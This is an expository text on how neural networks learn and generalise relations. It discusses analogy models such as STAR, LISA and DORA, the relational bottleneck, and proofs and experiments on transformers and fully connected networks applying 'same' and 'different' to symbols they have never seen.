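### Does priming count as analogy?

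French, who had worked on analogy programs in Hofstadter's tradition, thought priming was at most a small part of analogy. One of his examples was "puppy is to dog as watch is to what?" Most people would answer "clock", although a watch is not a clock's offspring. The third term changes how we understand the first pair, so we can't simply take a relation from the first pair and apply it to the third term.

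Markman and Laux objected that an analogy should also let us infer new facts about the target, which requires some way to decide which facts to carry over. A child may think that the Earth is flat like a pancake without expecting it to taste good with syrup. They argued that priming might help with part of this process, just as it helps us understand language without being a theory of language.

The replies to this objection are partly about what "analogy" should mean. Leech and colleagues distinguish the process from its result, so an automatic process can produce an analogy that we can explain. Thibodeau and colleagues argue that either their network makes analogies or some tasks psychologists have used to study analogy don't require a separate mapping process. Petrov had already accepted the second possibility for four-term problems, which he thought a child or an ape could solve without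 being able to map one structure onto another.

Greene found evidence that people can make some analogies unintentionally. In one experiment, participants learned by trial and error to choose face A over B, B over C, and C over A. They also learned to choose X over Y and Y over Z. Everyone who had learned only the second set went on to choose X over Z. Many of those who had also learned the cycle chose Z over X, without being aware that they were copying its pattern. But Phillips said that Leech and co-workers' network could not solve this kind of problem without training on the missing pair, so the experiment supports the idea of unintentional analogy more than it supports their model.

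Leech and co-workers proposed testing whether frontal damage does little harm to simple analogies, as it should if priming depends mainly on the temporal lobes and explicit mapping on the frontal lobes. Morrison and Cho describe an earlier experiment with four-term word problems that bears on this. Patients with semantic dementia, who had lost much of their knowledge of relations, did poorly on all the problems. Patients with frontal damage scored near chance when the wrong answer was more strongly associated with the third term than the right one was. Knowing the relation therefore seems to be necessary even for simple analogies, but people also need to resist strongly associated wrong answers, which priming alone doesn't explain.

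## What do networks that bind objects to roles do differently?

In the video game Pong, a paddle at the side of the screen moves up and down to meet a ball. If the screen becomes twice as tall, a player who learned to keep the paddle level with the ball can still play the same way, but one who learned a separate move for each position of the ball won't know what to do in the new half. The cognitive scientist Leonidas Doumas and co-workers used this example in *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer* (2019) to argue that a network must represent relations separately from the items they relate.

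On this view, the same units should stand for "above" whether a ball is above a paddle or a square is above a circle. But a unit that switches on whenever one thing is above another doesn't indicate which way to move the paddle. The network also needs role binding, which means recording which item is on top without changing its code for either item.

### One fact in three codes

Adding a vector for "above", one for the square and one for the circle gives the same total whether the square is above the circle or the circle is above the square. Researchers have found several ways to distinguish the two facts.

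Graeme Halford and co-workers used a three-way tensor product in their model STAR. It extends the outer product that Blank used for scenes. The network multiplies every entry of the relation's vector r by every entry of the upper item's vector a and every entry of the lower item's vector b:

T_ijk = r_i × a_j × b_k

If the vectors are (1, 0) for "above", (1, 0) for the square and (0, 1) for the circle, the products of their entries fill a block of eight units. The square above the circle switches on the unit at position 1, 1, 2, while the circle above the square switches on the one at 1, 2, 1. The network can store several facts by adding their blocks.

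To find what the square is above, we multiply each unit by the matching entries of "above" and "square", then sum over i and j. This gives (r · r)(a · a)b, which equals b, the vector for the circle, because r and a have length 1. Other stored facts don't interfere as long as the vectors for different items and relations are orthogonal.

The same operation can solve "mare is to foal as cow is to what?" The first pair retrieves "mother of", which then retrieves "calf" when combined with "cow". The memory must already contain the fact that a cow is the mother of a calf, much as Leech and co-workers' network must already have learned how a knife changes bread. But STAR can also represent relations that their network could not, because it uses different units for "Iraq threatens the United States" and "the United States threatens Iraq".

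The drawback is that the number of units needed grows rapidly with the number of items in a relation. If each vector has 100 entries, a relation between two items takes a million units and a relation among three takes 100 million. Halford linked this growth to the limits on how complex a relation people can handle at once.

John Hummel and Keith Holyoak's model LISA uses timing to bind objects to roles instead. It splits "above" into two roles, "higher" and "lower", each with its own units. To represent a square above a circle, the units for "higher" fire in synchrony with those for the square, and then the units for "lower" fire in synchrony with those for the circle. If the circle is on top, the same units fire in different pairs. When a unit fires is independent of how strongly it fires, so the timing can bind an item to a role without changing the code for either.

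A third solution is a memory with two columns, where each row pairs a role with the item that fills it. The network can look up either one to find the other.

| Code | Square above circle | Circle above square | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product (STAR) | Unit 1, 1, 2 is on | Unit 1, 2, 1 is on | The number of units multiplies with each extra item |
| Synchrony (LISA) | "Higher" fires with square, then "lower" with circle | "Higher" fires with circle, then "lower" with square | Only a few pairs can take turns |
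| Separate stores | Higher: square; lower: circle | Higher: circle; lower: square | Needs a searchable memory |

All three codes can take a new item without retraining because they work with any vector. They don't explain how a network detects relations, such as the square being above the circle. Researchers supplied STAR and LISA with these relations.

### How DORA learns relations

DORA, a descendant of LISA, learns relations from descriptions that contain only the properties of single objects. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization*, describe the process, which we can follow for "above":

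1. A preprocessor finds the objects in an image and codes their positions and sizes as amounts. The higher an object is, the more height units it activates.
2. A small circuit compares the heights of two objects. The object with the greater height wins a competition and fires first. The circuit attaches a feature for "more" to whichever object fires first and one for "less" to the other. If they fire together, both get "same".
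3. DORA compares objects from different scenes. If two of them both have "more" for height, that shared feature gets about twice as much input as a feature that only one of them has. A new unit forms strong connections to the most active features. After many comparisons, it responds to being higher and hardly at all to anything else about the objects.
4. An object that is higher always comes with one that is lower. When DORA compares two such pairs, another unit links the two roles into a single relation, "above".

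DORA's binding differs slightly from LISA's, because each role fires just before its item instead of at the same moment.

The circuit depends only on which object fires first, so it should also work for heights that never came up in training, and for width or size. In one simulation, DORA received 150 scenes of simple shapes, with no labels or feedback. Within 1,000 trials, it learned all 15 relations that Doumas and co-workers were looking for, such as "wider" and "same size". When they described each object on 50 dimensions instead of five and added 1,000 irrelevant features, DORA needed about 10,000 trials.

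### From Breakout to Pong

The main test of DORA was whether it could apply what it learned in one video game to another. In Breakout, the paddle is at the bottom of the screen and moves left and right. DORA first played 250 games with random moves and learned relations from the screens. It then played 1,000 more, using the points it scored to learn which move to make in each situation.

Four other networks also learned Breakout. Two were deep Q-networks, which learn from the score how much each move is worth. A third learned from examples of correct moves, and the fourth was a graph network, which represents the objects on the screen as linked points. All of them played Breakout well. They then played Pong without further training:

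| Network | Games of Breakout | Input | Score on Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 1,250 | Objects from the preprocessor | Good from the first game |
| Deep Q-network | 31,003 | Pixels | 0 |
| Deep Q-network | 20,739 | Objects from the preprocessor | 0 |
| Graph network | 10,000 | Objects from the preprocessor | 0 |
| Network trained on correct moves | 4,002 | Objects from the preprocessor | 0 |

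DORA had learned to move right if the ball was to the right of the paddle. It represented "move right" as a relation in which the paddle's new position is to the right of its old one. In Pong, "move up" puts the new position above the old one. DORA matched these two moves, carried over the rest of the rule, and inferred that it should move up if the ball was above the paddle.

This is a real analogy between two games, and the preprocessor can't be the reason DORA succeeded, because three of the networks that failed used the same one. But Doumas and co-workers gave DORA two kinds of help that the other networks didn't get. They specified which relations mattered in Breakout, and they coded DORA's moves as relations, which made "right" and "up" alike. The paddle in Breakout also never changes height, so the other networks couldn't learn how its height should affect their moves. A fairer comparison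 would have given an ordinary network the same relations as input features.

Doumas and co-workers also weakened the inhibition that keeps DORA's units firing in turn. When they did this after DORA had learned Breakout, it failed at Pong. DORA's transfer therefore depends on its binding, though a network of a different design might not need it.

Another comparison is less convincing. After playing Pong, DORA returned to Breakout with no significant loss, while the other networks played Breakout very badly. This may be because only the other networks had trained on Pong in between, so DORA had learned nothing new that could interfere.

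Telling DORA which relations to use avoids the problem of selecting them, which is hard because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of relations considered. Puebla and Doumas (2022) took up this problem in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*. They tested their model on Breakout, Pong and Demon Attack, which involve progressively more candidate relations.

Doumas and colleagues also tested DORA on six objects whose features it had never encountered. They gave it the facts that object 1 was bigger than object 2, 2 was bigger than 3, and 1 was bigger than 3, and that 4 was bigger than 5 and 5 was bigger than 6. In all 100 runs, DORA inferred that 4 was bigger than 6. Similarity between the objects could not have helped, so this is good evidence of relational extrapolation. However, the test doesn't show whether DORA could recognise relations between new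 objects, because it was given those relations and only had to reason with them.

### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

DORA's designers gave it special rules for learning and comparison. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, asked whether a network trained by ordinary back-propagation could learn to use roles if its architecture made this easier. Their Emergent Symbol Binding Network stores roles ("keys") separately from items ("values").

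An encoder turns each image in a series into a vector, which goes into the value store. A recurrent network called the controller writes a key next to each vector. When a new image arrives, the network compares its vector with each stored value by taking their dot product. It then retrieves a blend of the stored keys, weighted towards the best matches, and a confidence score that indicates how good those matches were. The controller receives only this blend and the score, not the images or their vectors.

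If the images are A, B and A again, the network stores A with one key and B with another. The second A matches the first, so the controller gets the first key back with high confidence. The controller would receive much the same sequence if the images were C, D and C, which is how the network avoids the earlier problem with CC and CD.

Webb and colleagues tested the network with images of 100 written characters. They trained it on some of them and used only the others in the test. There were four tasks:

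- Decide whether two characters are the same.
- Choose which of two pairs has the same relation, "same" or "different", as a source pair.
- Find the character missing from a second row that should contain the same three characters as the first.
- Complete a second row so that it follows the same pattern as the first (ABA, ABB or AAA).

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when training used as few characters as possible. The Neural Turing Machine is a recurrent network with a single external memory.

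| Task | Characters in training | Binding network | Transformer | Neural Turing Machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 2 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 50 |
| Matching pairs | 5 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 50 |
| Missing character | 5 | 99.7 | 32.1 | 34.0 | 25 |
| Pattern completion | 5 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 25 |

The training set for the first task contained just four problems. The keys the network wrote for new characters were very similar to those it wrote in training, as we would expect if keys represent roles rather than particular items.

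Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, attributed a similar advantage over the Neural Turing Machine to the split between the two stores, because both networks searched their memories by content. But the networks also differ in that the Neural Turing Machine's controller receives the image vectors directly, so it can learn associations with particular characters.

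A network without built-in binding can also extend these rules to new characters, but it needs much more variety in training than the binding network and depends more on how the items are coded. When the transformer was trained on 15 characters instead of two or five, it got at least 92% right on every task, and all its test characters were new. Part of this success may come from visual features that the characters share. When Webb and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one, the transformer did significantly worse and the binding network did not. These results support a weaker claim than Webb and colleagues' conclusion that binding is an essential ingredient of human-like abstraction.

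### A comparison hidden in the normalisation

All these scores depend on a preparatory step. Before the images reach the rest of the network, it rescales each number in their vectors, using the average and spread of that number across the images in the same problem. Webb and co-workers gave this step to every network in the table. Without it, the binding network did much worse on most of the tasks:

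| Task | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 100.0 | 50.1 |
| Matching pairs | 95.0 | 51.0 |
| Missing character | 99.7 | 62.0 |
| Pattern completion | 99.2 | 95.2 |

We can work out why the rescaling matters so much for pairs. If one entry is 3 for the first image and 7 for the second, the average is 5 and each value is 2 away from it, so subtracting the average and dividing by that distance gives −1 and 1. Any two unequal values also become −1 and 1, with the smaller becoming −1. If the images are identical, subtracting the average leaves only zeros, whichever character they show. The dot product of the two rescaled images is therefore zero for every identical pair and negative for every different one.

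In the first two tasks, then, the normalisation does much of the comparing of items. It isn't enough on its own, since the transformer had it too and still struggled after training on two characters. Webb and co-workers report that the binding network failed to learn the first task at all without it, though they say more tuning might have helped. Pattern completion is better evidence for binding, because the network scored 95.2% on it even without normalisation.

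### The relational bottleneck

The most important feature of this design may be that the controller receives comparisons between items but not the items themselves. Researchers call this kind of restriction on the later parts of a network a relational bottleneck.

The simplest version needs no keys. It compares every item with every other and passes on only the table of results. If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, this is the table for "ga ti ga":

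| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Wo fe wo" has the same table, but "wo fe fe" has a different one. A network that has learned to recognise the first table can therefore handle any ABA sequence, even if its syllables share nothing with those in training.

This bears on Blank's question because the test sequence lies outside the training space when described by its syllables, but its table of comparisons is already familiar. The bottleneck lets the network generalise by feature similarity over comparisons instead of extrapolating over items. McClelland and Plaut's code of "same" and "different" did this too, but the bottleneck adds a mechanism that can compute such a code for new items.

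### Did the designers supply the answer?

Chalmers and co-workers' objection to ready-made descriptions applies most strongly to STAR and LISA, whose designers wrote the relations by hand. Even the first version of DORA (2008) mostly learned from objects whose descriptions already included relational features.

The 2022 version answers part of the objection, since its input contains only amounts such as height and width. But its circuit has units that respond to whichever object fires first, to the one that fires later, or to both firing together. Training links these units to features, but the ability to distinguish more, less and same is built in. Doumas and colleagues reply that a learner has to start with some abilities, and that people may also be biased to detect a few basic relations and build others from them. This is a reasonable defence of DORA as a model of people, but DORA still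 doesn't show how a network that can't compare amounts could learn to do so.

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network takes pixels as input and is given no names for relations, so the objection that descriptions are hand-coded does not apply to it. But each image contains just one character, and the images arrive in a fixed order, so the network does not have to separate a scene into items or work out which items belong together. Webb and co-workers acknowledge that more complex scenes would probably require a way to attend to one object at a time.

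Blank's puzzle of the black square and the white circle shows why this matters. Suppose we code black, white, square and circle with one unit each. A black square then has a dot product of 1 with both a black circle, which shares its colour, and a white square, which shares its shape. If the bottleneck passes on only this number, the rest of the network can't tell the two cases apart. The encoder could learn to ignore shape, but then the network would fail when shape mattered. A better solution is to make several comparisons, each on different features. The network would still have to learn which comparison to use, and this is close to what Chalmers and co-workers meant by perceiving the situation.

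### Which relations can a comparison capture?

Webb and colleagues ask whether the strict separation in their network limits the relations and rules it can learn. All four of their tasks depend on whether items match, but many relations don't. A dot product also can't distinguish "larger than" from "smaller than", because it is the same in both directions. If we code size as a single number, comparing 5 with 2 gives 10, and so does comparing 2 with 5.

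A network can get round this by recoding the two items differently before it compares them. For example, it could turn the first size s into (s, 1) and the second size t into (1, −t). The dot product is then s − t, which is 3 for sizes 5 and 2 but −3 for 2 and 5. So a bottleneck can capture relations other than sameness, but the network must learn a suitable recoding, and one that works for the sizes in training may fail for others.

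DORA's circuit handles order from the start, but it is suited only to properties that come in amounts. If it receives one that doesn't, it may still label one object "more" and the other "less". Doumas and co-workers reply that DORA's learning method will work for any relation whose instances share a detectable property. Chasing, for example, can be defined by one object continuing to move towards another. They don't claim that every relation is spatial, and they concede that finding the shared property is the hard part.

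Some relations may not be present in the items' representations. In the one-hot code for Hinton's family trees, comparing the units for Penny and Victoria cannot show that Penny is Victoria's mother. STAR can store that fact because "mother of" has its own vector, but someone has to supply it.

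## When can a trained network apply a relation to symbols it has never seen?

Mathematicians have proved that some networks can extend "same" and "different" to new letters and that others can't, however long they train. Whether a network can do so depends largely on which changes to the letters have no effect on training.

### Why fully connected networks fail

In a fully connected network, each unit in one layer has its own weight to every unit in the next. Suppose we train such a network on AA, BB, AB and BA, using the one-hot code from the letter problem, and test it on CC and CD. In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, Tupper and Shahriari (2016) proved that many learning methods must give the same rating to pairs like CC and CD. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) showed in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* that the proof covers deep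 networks trained with back-propagation.

The proof uses a swap, τ, that exchanges C and D in the second position only. It turns CC into CD but leaves the four training pairs as they were. If R(T, w) is the rating that the network gives to w after training on the set T, then

R(T, CD) = R(τ(T), τ(CC)) = R(T, CC)

The first step only rewrites CD as τ(CC) and T as τ(T). The second step holds because τ only exchanges two input units, "C second" and "D second", whose initial weights are drawn at random from the same distribution. Making the same swap in training and in the test therefore doesn't change the average rating over many random starts, so CC and CD have the same average rating. In a single run, the network may rate CC higher, but it is just as likely to rate CD higher.

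Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a similar result for a large family of tasks. If we code "same" as 1 and "different" as −1, the expected squared error is at least 1 on one or both of CC and CD, which is no better than always answering 0. More layers or more training pairs don't help if the pairs never contain the new letters.

Tupper and Shahriari also tested this by training networks on the 24 pairs from AA to XX and 48 mismatched pairs. A network with one hidden layer rated AA close to 1 but YY and ZZ only about 0.3, no higher than mismatched pairs containing Y or Z. Adding layers made little difference.

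The network fails because its answer does not change when D replaces C in only one position of the pair CC. This replacement turns a matching pair into a mismatched one, so the answer should change. The answer should stay the same when a symbol is renamed consistently, as when D replaces C in both positions and CC becomes DD.

### Sharing weights between symbols

One solution is to build the right symmetry into the network. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, did this for the infant experiment's ABA and ABB sentences. They coded each sentence as a grid with a row for each of 12 syllables and a column for each position. These are two rows of the grid for "wo fe wo":

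| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wo | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| fe | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network applies each filter, a small set of weights, to every row. A filter that responds most strongly to 1, 0, 1 detects ABA sentences, and another can detect 0, 1, 1, the row for "fe" in "wo fe fe". The network then takes each filter's highest response over all the rows, so it doesn't matter which syllable produced it. Since the rows share their weights, training on "ga" also changes the weights for "wo", even though the units for "wo" are off.

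After training on 32 sentences, this network classified all four test sentences correctly, although they contained only new syllables. Without weight sharing, the average score was 45%. A similar design reached 100% accuracy, compared with 12%, on Marcus's problem of copying odd numbers after training on even ones.

These are clear successes outside Marcus's training space, with no shared input features. They don't contradict the narrower claim that a network fails if training adjusts each symbol's weights separately. But Mitchell and Bowers had to choose a different symmetry for each task, sharing weights between positions for the numbers and between syllables for the sentences. This meant the network didn't have to learn that the particular syllables were irrelevant.

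### Template tasks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues asked whether a transformer could learn this without a symmetry chosen for the task. Their templates use placeholders such as α and β, which they call wildcards, and can also contain fixed symbols. Different wildcards must stand for different symbols, and none may stand for a fixed symbol in the template. For example, the template ααβST matches QQRST but not QQQST, where α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, where β would be the fixed symbol S.

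Templates can describe more than matching letters. One of the tasks used short programs of these two forms:

- α = 1; β = −1; print(α), with the label 1
- α = 1; β = −1; print(β), with the label −1

The training and test programs use different variable names. To label a new program correctly, the network must identify which of the two variables the last instruction refers to.

A transformer represents each symbol by an embedding. Its attention layers multiply the embeddings by weights, take dot products between the results for different positions, and use those dot products to set how much information passes between positions. If the embeddings are random and have many entries, each has a large dot product with itself and a dot product near zero with any other. A transformer can therefore respond to a match between two positions even if the symbol they share is new.

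### The answer to the letter problem

We can now finish the example of CC and CD by giving each pair a table of matches (1) and mismatches (0), as the relational bottleneck does:

| | AA and CC | AB and CD |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 with position 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position 1 with position 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 with position 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 with position 2 | 1 | 1 |

CC has the same table of matches as AA, and CD has the same table as AB. We can use the dot product of two such tables as a kernel. It is 4 for two "same" pairs and 2 otherwise. To get the right answers in training, we set the multiplier α to ½ for AA and BB and to −¾ for AB and BA. The predictions for the new pairs are then:

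| Input | Similarity to AA | Similarity to BB | Similarity to AB | Similarity to BA | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | ½(4 + 4) − ¾(2 + 2) = 1 |
| CD | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ½(2 + 2) − ¾(2 + 2) = −1 |

Both are correct, though the method still generalises by similarity. A transformer's kernel is more complicated than this one because it also depends on which symbols two strings share. But when they share none, the table of matches still distinguishes the two templates.

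Boix-Adserà and colleagues turned this into a general condition. For each pair of templates, we take one string from each, with no symbols in common, and calculate the kernel's value. We then arrange these values in a matrix, N:

| | Letter-overlap kernel | Table-of-matches kernel |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" with "same" | 0 | 4 |
| "Same" with "different" | 0 | 2 |
| "Different" with "different" | 0 | 2 |

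If N has an inverse, the kernel can learn the labels and extend them to new symbols. The table-of-matches kernel's matrix has an inverse because its determinant is 4 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 4. The letter-overlap kernel's matrix contains only zeros, so it has no inverse. The main part of the proof shows that a transformer's kernel gives an invertible matrix for any set of templates, as long as no string matches two of them.

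### How many symbols does a transformer need?

The theorem also limits the error on a string with new symbols. With probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), the difference between the network's output and the correct label is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a chance of failure that we choose, and c and C are constants that depend on the task and the network. ρ measures how varied the symbols are. It is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol fills a wildcard in an example of a given template. If we fill the template αβ from m equally likely letters, each letter appears with probability 2/m, so ρ is m/2.

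More examples made from the same symbols reduce only the first term, which comes from noise in the labels. Halving the second term takes four times as many symbols.

We can't calculate from the theorem how many symbols a real transformer needs, because we don't know how large C is. The theorem covers an extremely wide network with one attention layer, where training changes only the last layer of weights and the rest stay random. In experiments that trained a transformer on the program task, accuracy on new variable names rose with more training data, but even for two simple templates the network needed surprisingly many examples.

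Boix-Adserà and colleagues used the proof to improve the network by adding one trainable number, a, to each attention head, one of several parallel units that compare positions. Increasing a makes attention depend more directly on whether two positions hold the same symbol. This change cut the data needed by about a factor of ten on several template tasks.

*When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, an extension by Guan and Bradic (2026), shows that the diversity number ρ leaves out important differences in how often training examples share a symbol. The paper studies tasks where the network has to choose between fixed labels. It says that two training examples "collide" when they share a symbol, which departs from the ideal case where only the template matters. With ten equally likely letters, ρ is 5, but two "same" pairs collide 10% of the time, a "same" and a "different" pair 20%, and two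 "different" pairs 38%.

How the collisions are spread across the training examples also matters. Two training sets can have the same ρ and the same number of collisions, but in one, most of the collisions may involve a few examples. Guan and Bradic proved that the network labels a new string correctly, with high probability, if the combined effect of the collisions is smaller than the margin by which the network would have been right without them. A network that doesn't meet this condition might still succeed. Like the earlier theorem, this one applies to networks in which only the last layer learns.

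### Copying a new symbol

Outputting a new symbol is harder than labeling one. In the simplest copying task, the template is α and the answer is α. A network might train on A → A, B → B and C → C, then be tested on D → D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that at the start of training, a transformer with very high-dimensional embeddings makes almost no progress on the new symbol while it improves on the old ones. Training changes the weights in directions given by the embeddings of A, B and C, and the embedding of D is nearly at right angles to all of them.

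The fix was to add another trainable number, b, to each attention head, which lets the head pass on a scaled copy of the embedding it receives. Increasing b helps with D as directly as it helps with A, B and C. The proofs cover only the start of training, but in experiments, large transformers failed at copying without this change and succeeded with it.

The two added numbers also helped with ordinary text. Adding both to each head of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, required only 288 more weights. When the model was trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles, the added numbers lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 64.0 to 60.5. With a larger set, they lowered it from 16.8 to 16.4.

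Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found another obstacle in problems with several new symbols. A transformer scores each symbol by taking the dot product of the symbol's output vector with the network's final activity. Many models also use this vector as the symbol's embedding. A symbol that never appears in training is never the right answer, so training keeps pushing its score down. This affects all unseen symbols in much the same way.

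Training usually also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. As a result, the vectors of two unseen symbols move closer together. Lazić and colleagues proved that each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between them by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, r is the greatest possible length of the final activity vector, and p is the highest probability that the network gives to either symbol. Once the network fits its training data well, p is close to zero, so the factor is less than 1. The two vectors eventually become nearly identical, and the network can hardly tell the symbols apart.

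Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" The networks had to write out their reasoning, which meant copying symbols. Training used between 150 and 9,600 symbols, and another 100 appeared only in the tests.

- A standard transformer failed if even one symbol was new.
- With extra attention heads for copying, it could handle one new symbol, but only the network trained on 9,600 symbols kept this ability to the end of training. All of them failed when every symbol was new.
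- If the symbol vectors stayed fixed at their random starting values, all the networks could generalise to new symbols, and the copying heads improved their accuracy.

Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked if the network had copying heads, enough variety in training, or both. When the resets stopped after 10,000 steps, the vectors of unseen symbols became nearly alike again, but most of the networks with copying heads still succeeded. The collapse therefore makes the problem harder but doesn't always prevent a solution.

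The same effect appears in Google's Gemma 3 language models, which have 99 symbols reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between these symbols' vectors was 0.78 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), compared with 0.09 for ordinary symbols. In the largest model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model on logic problems, the model needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused symbols, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives. So when a model fails on made-up symbols, the cause may partly be poor embeddings rather than not having learned the relation.

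### Random vectors

Fully connected networks can also succeed if we encode their inputs differently. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) agreed with Marcus that one-hot codes prevent generalisation to new items. They instead represented each item as a random vector that uses every input unit.

Each training example was a pair of vectors labeled as identical or different. The vectors had ten entries, and the network had one hidden layer of 100 units. None of the test vectors had appeared in training. The network did better than chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. It learned faster when the vectors had first been adjusted to encode a few properties, such as "blue" or "four-sided".

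Geiger and colleagues also showed that weights exist which solve the problem exactly. Hidden units can calculate the differences between corresponding entries, and the output can depend on

|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …

This sum is zero only if the two vectors are identical, whatever they represent.

Two further experiments addressed old objections. In one, a recurrent network learned to produce ABA sequences with new items after training only on correct examples, without any external signal about which sequences fitted the pattern. In the other, a network trained on pairs was used as a component in judging whether two pairs had the same relation, as AA and BB do. The network needed no further training, although the researchers chose how to connect the parts. This task is closer to analogy than the basic task because it compares relations.

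Geiger and colleagues understate the overlap between the test and training pairs when they say that the two have nothing in common except that both consist of vectors of the same size. Ten random vectors with ten entries each are almost always enough to build any other such vector as a weighted sum, so after a few training examples, a new item is already a weighted sum of old ones.

### Four hidden units are enough

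In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) examined how many symbols a network needs for this task and what it learns. They drew a fixed set of L random vectors, each with d entries, and trained fully connected networks only on pairs from this set. Every test pair used new vectors.

They first solved the problem by hand with four hidden units. Let S be the sum of the entries in the first vector and T the sum in the second. Each hidden unit passes on its total if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise:

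| Unit | Total | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S + T | 1 |
| 2 | −S − T | 1 |
| 3 | S − T | −ρ |
| 4 | T − S | −ρ |

In this solution ρ is just a positive weight and has nothing to do with diversity. The first two units have parallel weights, which means that they treat the two vectors alike. The other two have antiparallel weights, which are equal in size but opposite in sign for the two vectors. Together, the four units produce

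|S + T| − ρ|S − T|

A positive output means "same" and a negative one means "different". If the vectors are identical, S equals T, so the second part is zero and the output is positive. If S is 3, T is 1 and ρ is 10, the output is 4 − 20 = −16, which correctly indicates "different".

The network is always right about identical random vectors, and the chance that it is right about different ones is (2/π) × arctan(ρ). This chance is 50% when ρ = 1, 94% when ρ = 10 and 99.4% when ρ = 100. The remaining errors occur when two different vectors have almost the same sum. A larger network can compare the vectors in more ways and avoid some of these errors.

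### Rich and lazy training

Whether a network finds such a solution by training depends on how much its hidden layer changes. Tong and Pehlevan controlled this with a number γ, dividing the network's output by γ and multiplying the learning rate by γ². When γ is tiny, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit its training data while its hidden layer barely changes. Researchers call this lazy training. When γ = 1, the hidden layer has to change substantially, which they call rich training.

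Rich training produced the same structure as the solution by hand. Hidden units that favoured "same" developed parallel weights, and those that favoured "different" developed antiparallel ones. We can see why from a simplified unit that squares its total. If its weights are v₁ for the first vector and v₂ for the second, its average output is higher for "same" pairs than for "different" ones by

2(v₁ · v₂)/d

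This difference is largest when v₁ and v₂ point the same way, and most negative when they point in opposite directions. Tong and Pehlevan proved that such weights are optimal for the simplified network. For the network they actually used, they relied on an approximate argument, which predicts the following accuracy on new symbols after rich training on at least three symbols:

½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

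Here Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The predicted accuracy is 91% with three symbols, 97% with five and over 99.9% with ten, regardless of the number of entries d. The simulations closely matched these predictions.

A lazy network can learn the task too, because "same" and "different" pairs have different statistics. For example, the sum of the entries in a pair has twice the variance if the two vectors are identical. But the network needs many more symbols to use such differences. Tong and Pehlevan proved that the error falls at least as fast as a multiple of e^(−L/d²), so the number of symbols needed grows at most with the square of d. Doubling the number of entries could require four times as many symbols, and the simulations were consistent with this.

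Adding random noise to every vector, so that two copies of a symbol were no longer identical, did not remove the advantage of rich training. With enough training symbols, the rich networks did as well as an ideal solver given the process that generates new symbols and noise. The lazier networks mostly levelled off at lower scores.

The theorem about transformers also describes lazy training, since only the last layer learns. Lazy training succeeds in transformers because attention compares positions even before training. A fully connected network has no such comparison built in, so it benefits much more from changing its hidden layer.

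### Images

Tong and Pehlevan then tried fully connected networks on three kinds of image. Each task was to classify two things as the same or different, and the test used things that were not in the training data.

| Images | What counts as "same" | Result of richer training |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks of random black and white squares | Same pattern in different places | Fewer training patterns needed; perfect scores even in larger images |
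| Two shapes, each made of five squares | Same shape, possibly rotated | Fewer training shapes needed; some decline in larger images |
| Two photographs from CIFAR-100 | Same category, such as two tractors | Usually better, but the richest network did worst |

The shapes are a particularly good test of richness. Earlier researchers had found that a fully connected network needed a sequence of easier lessons to do better than chance on them, but the rich network didn't need these lessons.

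The photographs are weaker evidence that a network can learn a relation that applies to new categories. The networks that did best worked from features rather than pixels, and those features came from another network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two collections contain different photographs but share categories such as mushrooms and tractors, so a category that was new to the network under test may have been in the training data of the network that supplied its features. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that the richest network did badly because it had learned too much about individual training images.

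### Why the results don't conflict

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that fully connected networks fail on new symbols, while Tong and Pehlevan showed that they can succeed after training on only five symbols. The proof assumes that one-hot inputs go straight into a trainable layer. Tong and Pehlevan used random vectors as inputs, which they point out are equivalent to a one-hot code followed by a fixed embedding table. The fixed table explains the different results because it gives new symbols some overlap with old ones.

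With one-hot inputs, we can swap C and D in the second position without affecting A or B. But with random vectors, C might be slightly more similar to A than D is. No rotation or reflection can then turn C into D while leaving A unchanged, so the proof no longer applies.

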